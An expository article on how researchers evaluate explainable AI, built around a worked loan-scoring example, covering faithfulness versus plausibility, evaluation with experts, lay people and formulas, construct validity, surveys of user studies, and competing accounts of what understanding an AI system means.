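# Measuring whether AI explanations can be trusted: explanation metrics and the science of human understanding

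## What an explanation of an AI system is, and the two ways it can fail

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output, or how the system works in general. The idea is nearly as old as AI. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces it to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that people could follow because they would reason in a formal language. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004. Neural networks later made the need more pressing, because a single network can contain millions of parameters and nobody can tell why it produced an output by reading them. The field got a further push from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, which started a debate about a "right to explanation",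 and from a programme published by the American defence research agency DARPA to let users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 contributions and concluded that any definition of explainable AI has to mention an audience, because details that make a system clear to its engineers may not help a customer understand it. They also cite a definition of an explanation as an interface that is both an accurate proxy for the system and comprehensible to humans. These are different requirements, since accuracy depends on how well the explanation matches the system and comprehensibility depends on who is reading it.

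### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that has three inputs: monthly income, existing debt (both in thousands of euros) and years in the current job.

score = (4 × income) − (3 × debt) + (1 × years in job)

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 5 points. Anna earns 3,000 euros a month, owes 4,000 euros and has been in her job for two years. She gets 12 points for her income, loses 12 for her debt and gets 2 for her time in the job, so she scores 2 and the bank turns her down. The average applicant earns 3,500 euros a month, owes 2,000 euros, has been in their job for four years and scores 12. Anna asks why the bank rejected her application.

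A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its influence on one particular output. A simple way to get these numbers is to compare Anna with the average applicant. Her income is 500 euros below average, which lowers her score by 2 points. Her debt is 2,000 euros above average, which lowers it by 6, and she has been in her job two years less than average, which lowers it by 2. The attribution is therefore −2 for income, −6 for debt and −2 for years in job, which add up to −10, the gap between her score and the average. For models too complex for this arithmetic, researchers use methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the influence of each pixel, word or moment in a signal.

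A *saliency map* presents an attribution as colour. On Anna's application form, the debt line would be dark red and the other two lines pale pink. On an X-ray image or a heart trace, the colour would cover particular regions. Converting the attribution to colour loses some information. Dark red marks debt as the most influential entry but doesn't show whether Anna owes too much or too little. Readers can use common sense to work that out for debt, but they may not be able to for a patch of pixels.

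A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, Anna would have got the loan if she had owed 3,000 euros instead of 4,000 (12 − 9 + 2 = 5). She would also have got it with an income of 3,750 euros, or with five years in the job. Whoever designs the explanation has to choose which of these changes to give, and the choice affects what Anna does next.

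All of these are *local* explanations in Schwalbe and Finzel's usage, since they concern a single decision. A *global* explanation covers the whole model. For this bank, the printed formula would be enough, but printing out a neural network would not help anyone understand it. Most methods therefore offer a simplified stand-in for the model, so it matters whether the stand-in is good.

### From model to explanation, and from explanation to person

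Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, write that the promise of XAI depends on two things. The explanation must accurately reflect how the model reached its output, a property called *correctness*, faithfulness or fidelity, and that accuracy must then lead to understanding in the person who reads it. Many studies examine the link from model to explanation, but they consider the link from explanation to person largely untested. Anna's case shows how either link can fail while the other holds.

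The first way an explanation can fail is in the link from model to explanation. Suppose the bank's software estimates the attribution badly and prints income −6, debt −2, years in job −2. Anna reads it carefully. She knows that she needs 3 more points and that her income is 500 euros below average. If that shortfall lowered her score by 6 points, earning another 250 euros a month should raise it by 3. She takes on extra shifts, earns the 250 euros and applies again, but the real model gives her only 1 point for them, and she fails with a score of 3. She reasoned correctly from a wrong explanation, which led her away from paying off 1,000 euros of debt, and that would have got her the loan.

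A true explanation can still leave someone with a false belief. Suppose the software prints the correct attribution, with −2 for years in job. Anna has been in her job for two years, so she concludes that the bank took off a point for each year. Every year actually adds a point, and she gets −2 only because she has fewer years than the average applicant. If she changes employer before she reapplies, her score will fall. She may also misread the counterfactual and take 3,000 euros to be the bank's limit on debt. She might then tell this to her brother, who owes exactly 3,000, earns 2,500 and has also been in his job for two years. He would score 3 and be refused.

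Anna could hardly have noticed the faulty attribution, because people expect a bank to give income a heavy weight. How convincing people find an explanation is usually called its *plausibility*, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates sharply from faithfulness. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and will produce convincing prose about a model's decision, with no guarantee that the prose has anything to do with the model. It argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing therefore cannot test the link from model to explanation, and it is a poor test of the other link too. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) asks what allows people to understand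 a faithful explanation as accurate to the model. It rejects plausibility as the answer, since an explanation can be persuasive regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

Misreadings like Anna's also occur in experiments. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy curves. Each curve contained a peak or a valley, camouflaged by random wiggles of similar size, that determined whether a simulated AI labelled the curve A or B. A heatmap over the curve marked the region that counted, and participants had to predict the label, first in 20 practice trials with feedback and then in 20 test trials without it. For 51 of the participants, the heatmap was fully correct apart from some visual noise. They predicted 69% of the labels correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Of these 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 right, while many of the others stayed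 close to chance. Only 14 could name the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI was using. The figures probably understate what an attentive reader could do, because some of the curves were ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, and the researchers could not fully check how hard their online participants tried. Even so, many people failed with a correct explanation. The heatmap showed them where to look but not what to look for, as the red shading does on Anna's form.

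Using curves with no everyday meaning prevents people from relying on what they already know. A loan officer who ignores a faulty attribution and assumes from experience that debt gets applications refused will predict Anna's refusal correctly. A test would count that prediction in the explanation's favor, even though it came from the officer's prior knowledge.

### Evaluation with experts, with lay people and by formula

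In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the possible tests of whether explanations work into three kinds, whose names the field still uses.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations by having experts do the real task, or part of it. The bank's loan officers would review actual files with and without explanations, and researchers would count how many wrongful refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help on the same task. Such a study is expensive because it directly measures how well the explanation serves its purpose.

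*Human-grounded evaluation* still tests people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can replace experts. Researchers may ask them which of two explanations is better, or use *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts what the AI will output for a given input, whether or not that output is right. The experiment with the curves was of this kind. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than loan officers, and the experimenter can hold distractions constant. However, the method assumes that the simplified task has kept whatever matters in the real one.

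*Functionally-grounded evaluation* scores an explanation with a formula, without involving people, and uses the score as a proxy for quality. Some formulas estimate correctness, and others measure properties that should make an explanation easier to read, such as brevity. For Anna's bank, one could count the inputs an explanation mentions and prefer the smaller number. An attribution that listed only debt would then score better than one that listed all three inputs. The shorter version may save Anna effort, or it may leave her believing that income is irrelevant. The count is the same in either case, so one can find out whether she understands the model better only by studying readers.

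This is why evaluation by formula depends on evidence from people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for types of model that human experiments have already validated, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. They describe two typical studies. One improves the accuracy of a model of a supposedly interpretable type, and the other makes a model sparser than its rivals. Both require earlier experiments showing that the model type, or the sparsity, helps human readers.

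Formulas are still useful in practice, because a developer may compare hundreds of variants of a method in a week and cannot recruit participants for each. But this only justifies using a formula once somebody has checked it against people. To organise the checking, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks in the rows, explanation methods in the columns and human performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then extract the factors that make explanations useful. They admitted that filling the table would be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application. When researchers have compared formulas with people's judgements, the two have not always agreed. For example, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that the common automated scores for counterfactuals are only weakly related to human ratings of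 quality, even in combination.

### What it takes to measure something nobody can see

Nobody can observe understanding directly, any more than intelligence or anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term *construct* for an attribute that we postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test performance. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*, and found that researchers there tend to confuse a construct with the procedure used to measure it. Their examples include software that selects American patients for extra medical care. The construct was how much care a patient needs, but the software used past costs instead. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, and in one such system they made up only 18%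 of the patients selected.

A measurement can go wrong in two ways, which a simple equation for measuring a person's height keeps apart:

measured height = true height + error

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the truth. The smaller the scatter, the higher the measure's *reliability*. The errors may also lean to one side. For example, Jacobs and Wallach mention that both men and women overstate their heights on dating websites, men more often and by more. Collecting more profiles will not remove this error. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it claims to capture, and a measure can be highly reliable without being valid. Validity has several aspects. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), a current guideline for building psychological scales, has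 developers test the four in the table below. The examples assume a written test of how well people understand the loan model.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Similar results when nothing relevant has changed | Anna gets nearly the same mark on Monday and on Friday |
| Content validity | Items that cover the whole construct | The questions deal with income, debt and years in job, not with debt alone |
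| Convergent validity | Agreement with other sound measures of the same construct | People with high marks also do well when an examiner questions them about the model |
| Discriminant validity | No more overlap with other constructs than theory leads one to expect | The marks do not simply rank people by skill at arithmetic |
| Criterion validity | A relation to some outcome outside the test | Loan officers with high marks catch more wrongful refusals |

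Criterion validity seems the most useful of these, and it might be enough for a bank that only wants to catch wrongful refusals. But Cronbach and Meehl saw that it requires an outcome everyone accepts as the standard. Neither anxiety nor understanding has one, since someone may predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe its rule. The evidence then has to come from a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the test also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and, just as importantly, hardly correlates with career aims.

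Agreement between measures can mislead when none of them has passed such a test. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, two scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend will tend to agree if both count arrests as crimes, but their agreement does not show that arrests are a fair stand-in for crimes. Likewise, two formulas for explanation quality may agree only because they share an assumption.

Research on explanations offers an example of reliability without discriminant validity. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that detects fake product reviews, used questionnaire scales meant to measure six distinct qualities of an explanation. The items within each scale were consistent with one another, with reliability coefficients between .71 and .88, where 1 is perfect consistency. But the six scales overlapped so heavily that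 many pairs failed the usual statistical tests of distinctness. The study kept them separate on the grounds that each scale was sound in itself and that earlier work treats the qualities as different. That choice is conceptually defensible, but it does not show that respondents were judging six qualities rather than reporting one general impression of whether they liked the explanation.

Suppose a developer scores two explanations with a formula that runs from 0 to 1, and one gets 0.8 and the other 0.6. A second run may well reproduce both scores, and the formula may even give a fair estimate of how closely each explanation follows the model. But Anna can misread even a perfect attribution, so neither fact shows how well she understands either explanation. What would justify saying that the explanation scoring 0.8 is better understood than the other?

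## How researchers have evaluated explanations, and why tests on people are rare

Finding out which of two explanations people understand better requires giving both to readers and testing what they learned. Researchers who propose explanation methods often skip this test. Estimates of how often vary greatly, mostly because the reviewers counted in different ways.

### Counting the papers that involve people

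The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a large database of scientific literature. The final search found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentions explainable AI or a near-synonym such as interpretable machine learning. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase suggesting that people took part, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these papers. They set 16 aside as off topic, found no test on people in 109 and found one in the other 128, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

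Nobody scored the remaining 18,001 papers. The calculation assumes that none of them tested anything on people, based only on the wording of their titles and abstracts. To count, a paper needed "human", "user" or a close variant just before one of seven terms: experiment, test, trial, evaluate, validate, feedback or interview. The list omits "study", although the field usually calls such a test a "user study", so an abstract announcing "a user study with 40 radiologists" would not match on those words. The search would also miss a paper that describes its participants only in the main text. The true number is almost certainly higher than 128, but the search can't show by how much. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, but they chose that factor as an illustration and did not estimate it.

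The count could also be distorted in other ways. The 18,254 papers include some that use explanations to make scientific discoveries and never claim to help a lay reader, though Suh and colleagues believe these are a small minority. The count also treated a paper as validated if it included any experiment with people. Thirteen of the 128 validated papers did not say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. People can say yes to that even when an explanation is wrong, as Anna could have about the faulty attribution that led her to work extra shifts.

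Reviewers who read the papers find more tests on people. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They kept the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and categorized each by hand. One in five evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few reasonable-looking examples that the researchers may have picked for that reason.

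These choices explain much of the gap between 20% and 0.7%. A search of abstracts can miss a user study that someone reading the full paper would notice. Nauta and colleagues also counted only papers that proposed a method, where one would most expect an evaluation, while the Scopus search included any paper that mentioned the subject. Their figure may be slightly low for the field as a whole, because they did not read appendices and their twelve conferences did not include CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where tests on people are routine.

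The shares are even higher in smaller reviews. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, looked at the reading list of a workshop on the subject and found tests on people in 4 of the 14 relevant papers that had something to test. (The appendix lists all four, although Suh and colleagues report none.) Wells and Bednarz (2021) found them in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Anjomshoae and colleagues (2019) found them in 59% of 62 studies.

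| Review | Sample | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 papers from a workshop reading list | 29% |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 studies | 59% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers mentioning explainable AI | 0.7% |

Only the keyword search puts the share of papers that test explanations on people below 1%. The best available estimate for papers that propose a method at a leading AI conference is one in five, based on work up to 2020. The share across all writing on explainable AI is probably lower, but nobody has measured it well.

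### What the existing user studies measure

User studies are most useful when researchers can compare their results. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations on people and compared at least two conditions, such as an explanation and no explanation. The review excluded explanations of images. Only 19 papers used an evaluation framework, such as a standard questionnaire, that another paper in the sample also used. In the rest, researchers wrote their own questions or adapted them from a study that no other paper in the sample drew on.

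The papers assessed 30 different properties between them. Trust in the AI system was the most common, assessed in 46 of the papers' 77 studies, followed by understanding of the system, in 31. The sample favours both because the reviewers used "trust" and "understandable" as search terms. Only 20 studies measured how well people performed a task.

Even researchers who chose the same questionnaire changed it. Four studies used a DARPA-funded satisfaction scale that originally had nine questions. Two of them used eight questions with five answer options, and another used five questions with seven options. The fourth did not report which questions it used. These changes make scores hard to compare. If one bank reports an average satisfaction of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and another reports 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, both averages lie three quarters of the way up their scales. But if the first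 bank dropped the question about whether the explanation was complete, and its customers would have given that question low scores, the matching averages don't show that both banks' customers were equally satisfied.

Kim and colleagues reviewed studies to find out whether giving people an explanation is better than giving them none. Some studies found a benefit, some found none, and others found a benefit only on certain measures, for certain users or with certain formats. Because the studies differed in what they measured and how, the reviewers could not tell whether the explanations or the measurements caused the disagreement.

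In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and checked how many of the questionnaires used had already been at least partly validated.

| What the questionnaire was meant to measure | Questionnaires | At least partly validated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 28 | 4 |
| Understandability of the system | 18 | 5 |
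| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |

The 65 studies are probably better documented than most, because Mangold and colleagues excluded papers that did not report their measures. Only 26 of them measured how useful people found the explanation or how satisfied they were with it. A study that measures only opinions of the whole system may find that people like it for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The review appeared in October 2025, but its sample ends in 2023, so it does not show whether practice has improved since.

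Validation would not fix every problem in that table either. Mangold and colleagues define understandability as how easy people feel it is to understand the system. Even a perfectly validated questionnaire of this kind would measure only that feeling, so it would record Anna's sense that she understood without testing whether she did.

### Why tests on people are rare

Expense is a plausible reason that tests on people are rare, especially when the intended readers are experts. In the sample of Kim and colleagues, studies with expert users had 24 participants on average, and one had only two. Studies with lay people averaged 141 when the participants were the system's intended users and 165 when they were not. Qi and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues quote, note that small changes to a method's settings can easily generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could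 test on people. The evidence is indirect, though, since none of these reviews asked researchers why they had left people out.

Some researchers leave out user studies on principle, and Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments. One is that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that faithfully shows something strange about a neural network will score badly in a user study. Another is that results from user studies are rarely replicable or even comparable. Critics also object that the online platforms that supply many participants pay workers badly.

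The argument about expectations is a good reason not to ask people which explanation they prefer. It is a much weaker reason not to ask them to predict what the AI will do, because a participant who trusts a comfortable but false explanation will tend to predict badly. Reviews of user studies support the critics on replication, but researchers could respond by standardising the studies. Suh and colleagues add that machine learning researchers already accept similar flaws in the standard test sets they rely on, which also contain human biases and may not match the intended use.

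There is a better case for postponing tests on people. Greenberg and Buxton, writing about usability research in general, warn that testing a design too early can lead researchers to drop a good idea or promote a poor one. Miller and colleagues also accept studies without people for methods in early development, and do not think every paper needs a human experiment. These arguments explain why a first paper might contain no user study, but not why so many methods are never tested on people.

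Publication habits probably matter too. All the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed had been accepted at leading conferences, and a third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, so reviewers at those conferences cannot have insisted on more. According to Suh and colleagues, papers without a human test almost always report how well the algorithm performs, sometimes with a few sample explanations. Some claim that their method is explainable by design, and others assume that a short explanation in plain language will be clear. No one seems to have tested directly whether adding a user study helps or hurts a paper's chances of acceptance.

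Miller, Howe and Sonenberg proposed a deeper cause. Their subtitle, *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, borrows from a book which argued that software is hard to use because programmers design it for themselves. They suspected that AI researchers were also designing explanations for themselves and ignoring decades of work on how people explain things to one another. To check, they scored the papers on the workshop reading list. A paper got one point if it cited research on human explanation based on behavioural experiments, and two if it also built its own algorithm on such research. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 scored zero, four scored one and one scored two. They left the last unscored because they could not find one of its references.

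People often cite this paper as evidence that the field lacks psychologists, but it counted citations and did not look at who wrote the papers it surveyed. The survey is also very small, and the paper itself calls it a light scan. In its appendix, the four papers that tested their explanations on people all scored zero for citing social science, and none of the five that drew on social science reported such a test. One of the four, the paper that introduced LIME, used its own series of experiments to work out how people judge explanations.

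Most papers ignored research that would have helped researchers design better tests. Miller and colleagues report that the probability that a stated cause is true is not people's most important criterion when they judge an explanation. People also care whether the explanation is useful and relevant, and they disproportionately favour simple explanations, even over more likely ones. A researcher who knew this would hesitate to use people's ratings to test whether an explanation had taught them the truth.

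The lack of an agreed procedure for user studies perpetuates itself. Each team must invent its own tasks and questions, which makes the study more expensive, and then publishes one more measure that nobody else uses. In a talk at a 2025 seminar, the philosopher Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, which together propose nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. Many of the names overlap or mean the same thing. Nauta and colleagues had reduced the list to twelve properties, but their catalogue deals mainly with scores that need no participants.

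### What DARPA and the regulators asked for

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals already stressed keeping people in the loop and evaluating systems with them more intensively. The programme's aims all concerned what users would understand and do. On the technical side, researchers tried to make neural networks learn features that people could interpret, to build models with an explicit causal structure, and to derive explainable versions of existing black boxes. They would have to study users to find out whether this work achieved the programme's aims, because inspecting the software could not show what users understood or did.

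The DARPA programme also funded *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019). They urged AI researchers to report experiments as psychologists do, by describing the participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions. They also advised researchers to evaluate the person and the machine together, since an AI and its user may each do well alone but badly as a team. To study users' mental models, they recommended having people predict the AI's decisions and then interviewing them.

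Mueller and colleagues also noticed that experiments implicitly leave participants to explain the system to themselves. In the experiment with the camouflaged curves, some people may have worked out the rule from the feedback during practice, with little help from the heatmap. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving a control group the same practice without an explanation, which is one reason to report the control conditions.

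Lawmakers and standards bodies have also asked for understandable explanations. The GDPR, as Kim and colleagues note, entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". NIST, the American standards institute, made "meaningful" one of its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defining it as understandable to the intended audience. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part such a system played in certain decisions about them. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so these rules matter to applicants like Anna.

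None of these texts specifies a test of whether people have understood an explanation. A bank could send Anna the correct attribution, including the −2 for years in job, and reasonably believe that it had given her meaningful information. It would have no reason to find out that she had drawn the wrong conclusion about changing employer. Companies also have more time before Article 13 binds them. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

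### Study designs for others to reuse

*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, describes a spring 2025 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, where twenty researchers from AI and human-computer interaction met to design experiments that other teams could reuse. The group first defined the criteria a study might measure and stated whether the evidence for each comes from the model or from people. It separated *perceived understanding*, which a questionnaire can capture, from *actual understanding*, which requires a test. Measuring both shows whether people overestimate what they know. The group also wanted researchers to check that an explanation is correct before showing it to anyone, so that they could rule out a false explanation as the cause of any failure in the user study.

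It then sketched three studies. In one, medical experts correct an AI that sorts images of tumours into five types, two of which are easy to confuse. Each expert sees 20 images, and the AI gets three of them wrong. Some experts see only the AI's answers, and others also see one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers measure how accurately the experts decide and whether the AI improves after retraining on their corrections. This design tests whether an explanation helps in practice, and it includes a comparison group with no explanation, which many published studies lack.

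The small number of errors is a weakness because it leaves little data on the cases that matter most. The group kept it low because people quickly lose trust in an AI that is often wrong. The five kinds of explanation and the control make six conditions. If a team recruited 24 experts, the average that Kim and colleagues found, and assigned each to one condition, every condition would have four experts and only 12 chances to catch an error. That is too few to detect a modest benefit, so a team would need many more experts or fewer kinds of explanation.

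The hiring study is designed to test whether explanations help people judge if an AI that screens job applicants is fair. Participants look at different versions of the system and fill in a questionnaire from the point of view of an applicant, a hiring manager, a job centre employee or a watchdog. Online participants can play applicants, but the group doubted they could play hiring managers convincingly. The study mostly collects opinions about fairness, which an explanation could improve without revealing anything about how the AI treats people.

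In the most detailed design, a nurse must decide which patient gets the one free bed in intensive care. The nurse first chooses without help, then sees the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency and makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking, a second also sees a counterfactual explanation, and a third also sees a feature attribution that compares the patients. The AI is right in 80% of cases.

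By recording the nurse's choice before and after the AI's advice, researchers can separate cases that a simple accuracy score would combine. A nurse who sticks with a wrong choice after the AI recommends the right patient has relied on it too little, and one who follows a wrong recommendation has relied on it too much. The proposal counts following correct advice as appropriate reliance, but a complete analysis would also credit nurses who overrule the AI when it is wrong. If an explanation only made the AI more persuasive, nurses would agree with it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and researchers would see this only by counting the two separately.

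None of the three designs has results, and a team would still have to write most of the questions and choose the number of cases. The intensive care study includes a direct test of understanding, in which nurses see new patients and predict how the AI will rank them. The group made this test optional because a hospital cares most about whether the right patient gets the bed. A nurse could choose the right patient through medical knowledge alone, without understanding the AI.

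## What it means to understand an AI system

To test whether a nurse or a loan applicant understands an AI system, researchers must first decide what counts as understanding, and they disagree. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions of an explanation. Three define it as information that makes or helps people understand something, and the fourth as information that makes the thing interpretable. The paper's own definition also relies on the word "understanding", so it leaves open what understanding is. There are four main accounts of understanding, and each leads to a different measure.

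### A wrong rule that works

The differences are clearest when someone predicts an AI system correctly but states the wrong rule. Suppose Ben advises people who apply to Anna's bank. From the decisions he has seen, he concluded that the bank lends to anyone whose monthly income is at least as high as their debt. In fact, the bank still requires 5 points from its formula, (4 × income) − (3 × debt) + (1 × years in job).

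| Application | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Bank's decision | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Anna's brother | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2 | 3 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Average applicant | 3,500 | 2,000 | 4 | 12 | Loan | Loan |
| High earner | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 13 | Loan | Loan |
| Anna with less debt | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 5 | Loan | Loan |
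| Anna with more income | 3,750 | 4,000 | 2 | 5 | Loan | Refusal |
| Anna with more years in the job | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 5 | Loan | Refusal |

Ben gets the first four applications right. He gets two of the three altered versions of Anna's application wrong, because his rule gives income too little weight and leaves out time in the job.

His colleague Carla gets all seven right. After many years she can tell at a glance which applications will succeed, but when someone asks her for the rule, she gives the same one as Ben. Unlike him, she doesn't follow it. If we tested them on only the first four applications and then asked for the rule, we could not tell them apart.

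In the experiment with the camouflaged curves, at least nine of the 23 people who predicted well could not name the peaks and valleys that determined the label.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers often describe understanding by what it allows a person to do. One such account, developed for explainable AI, groups these abilities into six clusters ordered roughly from less to more demanding, with intervening and explaining at the same level.

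| Ability | What the person can do | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output or other piece of information stands for | Read "−6" next to debt as six points lost |
| Assessing | Judge when an output or process is inadequate | Notice that a refusal depended on something that should not count |
| Predicting | Say what the system will do with a given input | Say whether Anna's brother will get a loan |
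| Intervening | Find a change that brings about a chosen result | Work out that Anna should pay off 1,000 euros |
| Explaining | Say what caused an output, or how the parts work together | Tell Anna how the three inputs produced her score |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system that would meet given requirements | Write a scoring formula that is accurate and fair |

People can learn to predict a system's decisions by watching enough cases, without knowing how it works. To intervene, they have to reason backwards from the result they want, which usually requires knowing which inputs matter. Ben would correctly tell Anna to pay off 1,000 euros, but he would also wrongly tell her that staying in her job could not help. Carla could find every change that works by imagining different applications, but neither she nor Ben can explain a decision correctly.

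On this account, whether Ben understands the bank's model depends on what he needs to do with it. An applicant who plans to reapply has to predict and intervene. An auditor who checks whether the bank treats different groups fairly has to assess statistics about the model's decisions and predict whether those decisions will stay fair. Researchers would therefore test the ability that matters in a given setting. The clusters also don't form a strict hierarchy, since someone may be able to explain a decision without knowing enough about lending to judge whether it was appropriate.

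The philosopher Krishnan (2020) objects to a similar account of interpretability, arguing that such abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what defines it. The same objection applies to understanding. A person might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. Someone else might repeat an explanation without understanding it, or guess the output correctly because the system has only two possible outputs.

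Proponents of the abilities account reply that repetition and guesswork do not really count as explaining and predicting, so researchers should ask people to rephrase an explanation or predict a range of altered cases. They concede that, on a more demanding philosophical view, abilities may be only fallible signs of understanding. If so, researchers would need to validate a prediction test like any other indirect measure.

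### Knowing how and knowing that

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into two types. *Comprehension* is knowing that something is the case, and people can put this knowledge into words. *Enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something. Each can range from shallow to deep.

Their example of deep enabledness with shallow comprehension is a native English speaker who always knows whether to say "she is running" or "she runs" but cannot explain why. Carla's knowledge of the bank is similar. The opposite case is a language learner who can recite the grammar but cannot produce the right form in conversation. At the bank, this would be a trainee who knows the formula by heart but predicts badly when a customer is waiting.

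Ben's enabledness is shallower than Carla's. Buschmeier and colleagues regard enabledness as deep when people can use what they know flexibly in new contexts, and Ben's rule fails as soon as Anna's application changes. To measure this depth, the researchers recommend tasks that range from close copies of the cases in the explanation to new ones. They also suggest pairing a task with a questionnaire, because someone who completes the task but can't say how they did it probably has shallow comprehension.

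But a wrong answer to the questionnaire can be misleading. As a skill becomes automatic, the knowledge behind it gets harder to put into words, so Carla may have known the rule once. Buschmeier and colleagues also cite research by Susan Goldin-Meadow and others on learners who failed mathematical problems and could not explain their solutions. Some made gestures that contained information relevant to the right answer, which a written questionnaire would have missed. These learners were more likely to benefit from further explanation.

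Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that anyone in real life combines the deepest enabledness with shallow comprehension. They think each type of understanding helps the other grow, and that comprehension is visible only in what a person does. That makes it hard to test either one alone. Researchers can still report a separate score for each, which in Carla's case would show a difference that an average would hide.

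### A mental model that matches the system

Another account compares the picture in a person's head with the system itself. *How to Answer Why* (2020) proposes to judge an explanation by how much closer it brings the user's mental model to the system's actual functioning. In the simplest version, which looks only at inputs and outputs, researchers would calculate:

match = share of inputs for which the person's prediction equals the system's output

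effect of the explanation = match after it − match before it

A Bayesian theory of how people read explanations builds on this account. It is appealing because it quantifies understanding without requiring people to describe what they know. By this measure, Carla understands the bank's model completely, regardless of what she says about it.

Ben's score depends on which applications the test includes. He matches the bank on all of the first four, but on five of the seven in the table, or 71%. If few real applicants have both high debts and many years in the job, he could match the bank on almost all of them. A researcher who wants a single score has to decide how much each kind of input should count, and the account doesn't specify how.

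Matching a system's outputs is also a weaker requirement than matching how it works. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) illustrates the difference with a light switch. A person with a *functional* mental model knows that flipping the switch turns on the light. A person with a *structural* one knows that the switch closes a circuit and lets a current heat the filament, and can apply this to other circuits. According to *How to Answer Why*, a closer match with the system's functioning should produce more accurate predictions. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence of a close match, because Ben and Carla both predict the first four applications perfectly without knowing the formula.

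Mueller and colleagues add that a good mental model helps a user understand a system's limits and boundary conditions. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes several ways researchers have tried to measure mental models. Some asked users to predict when an AI model would fail, while others recorded how accurately users predicted its output and how long the users' own explanations were. Length alone would be a poor guide to Ben's understanding, since he could talk about his rule at length.

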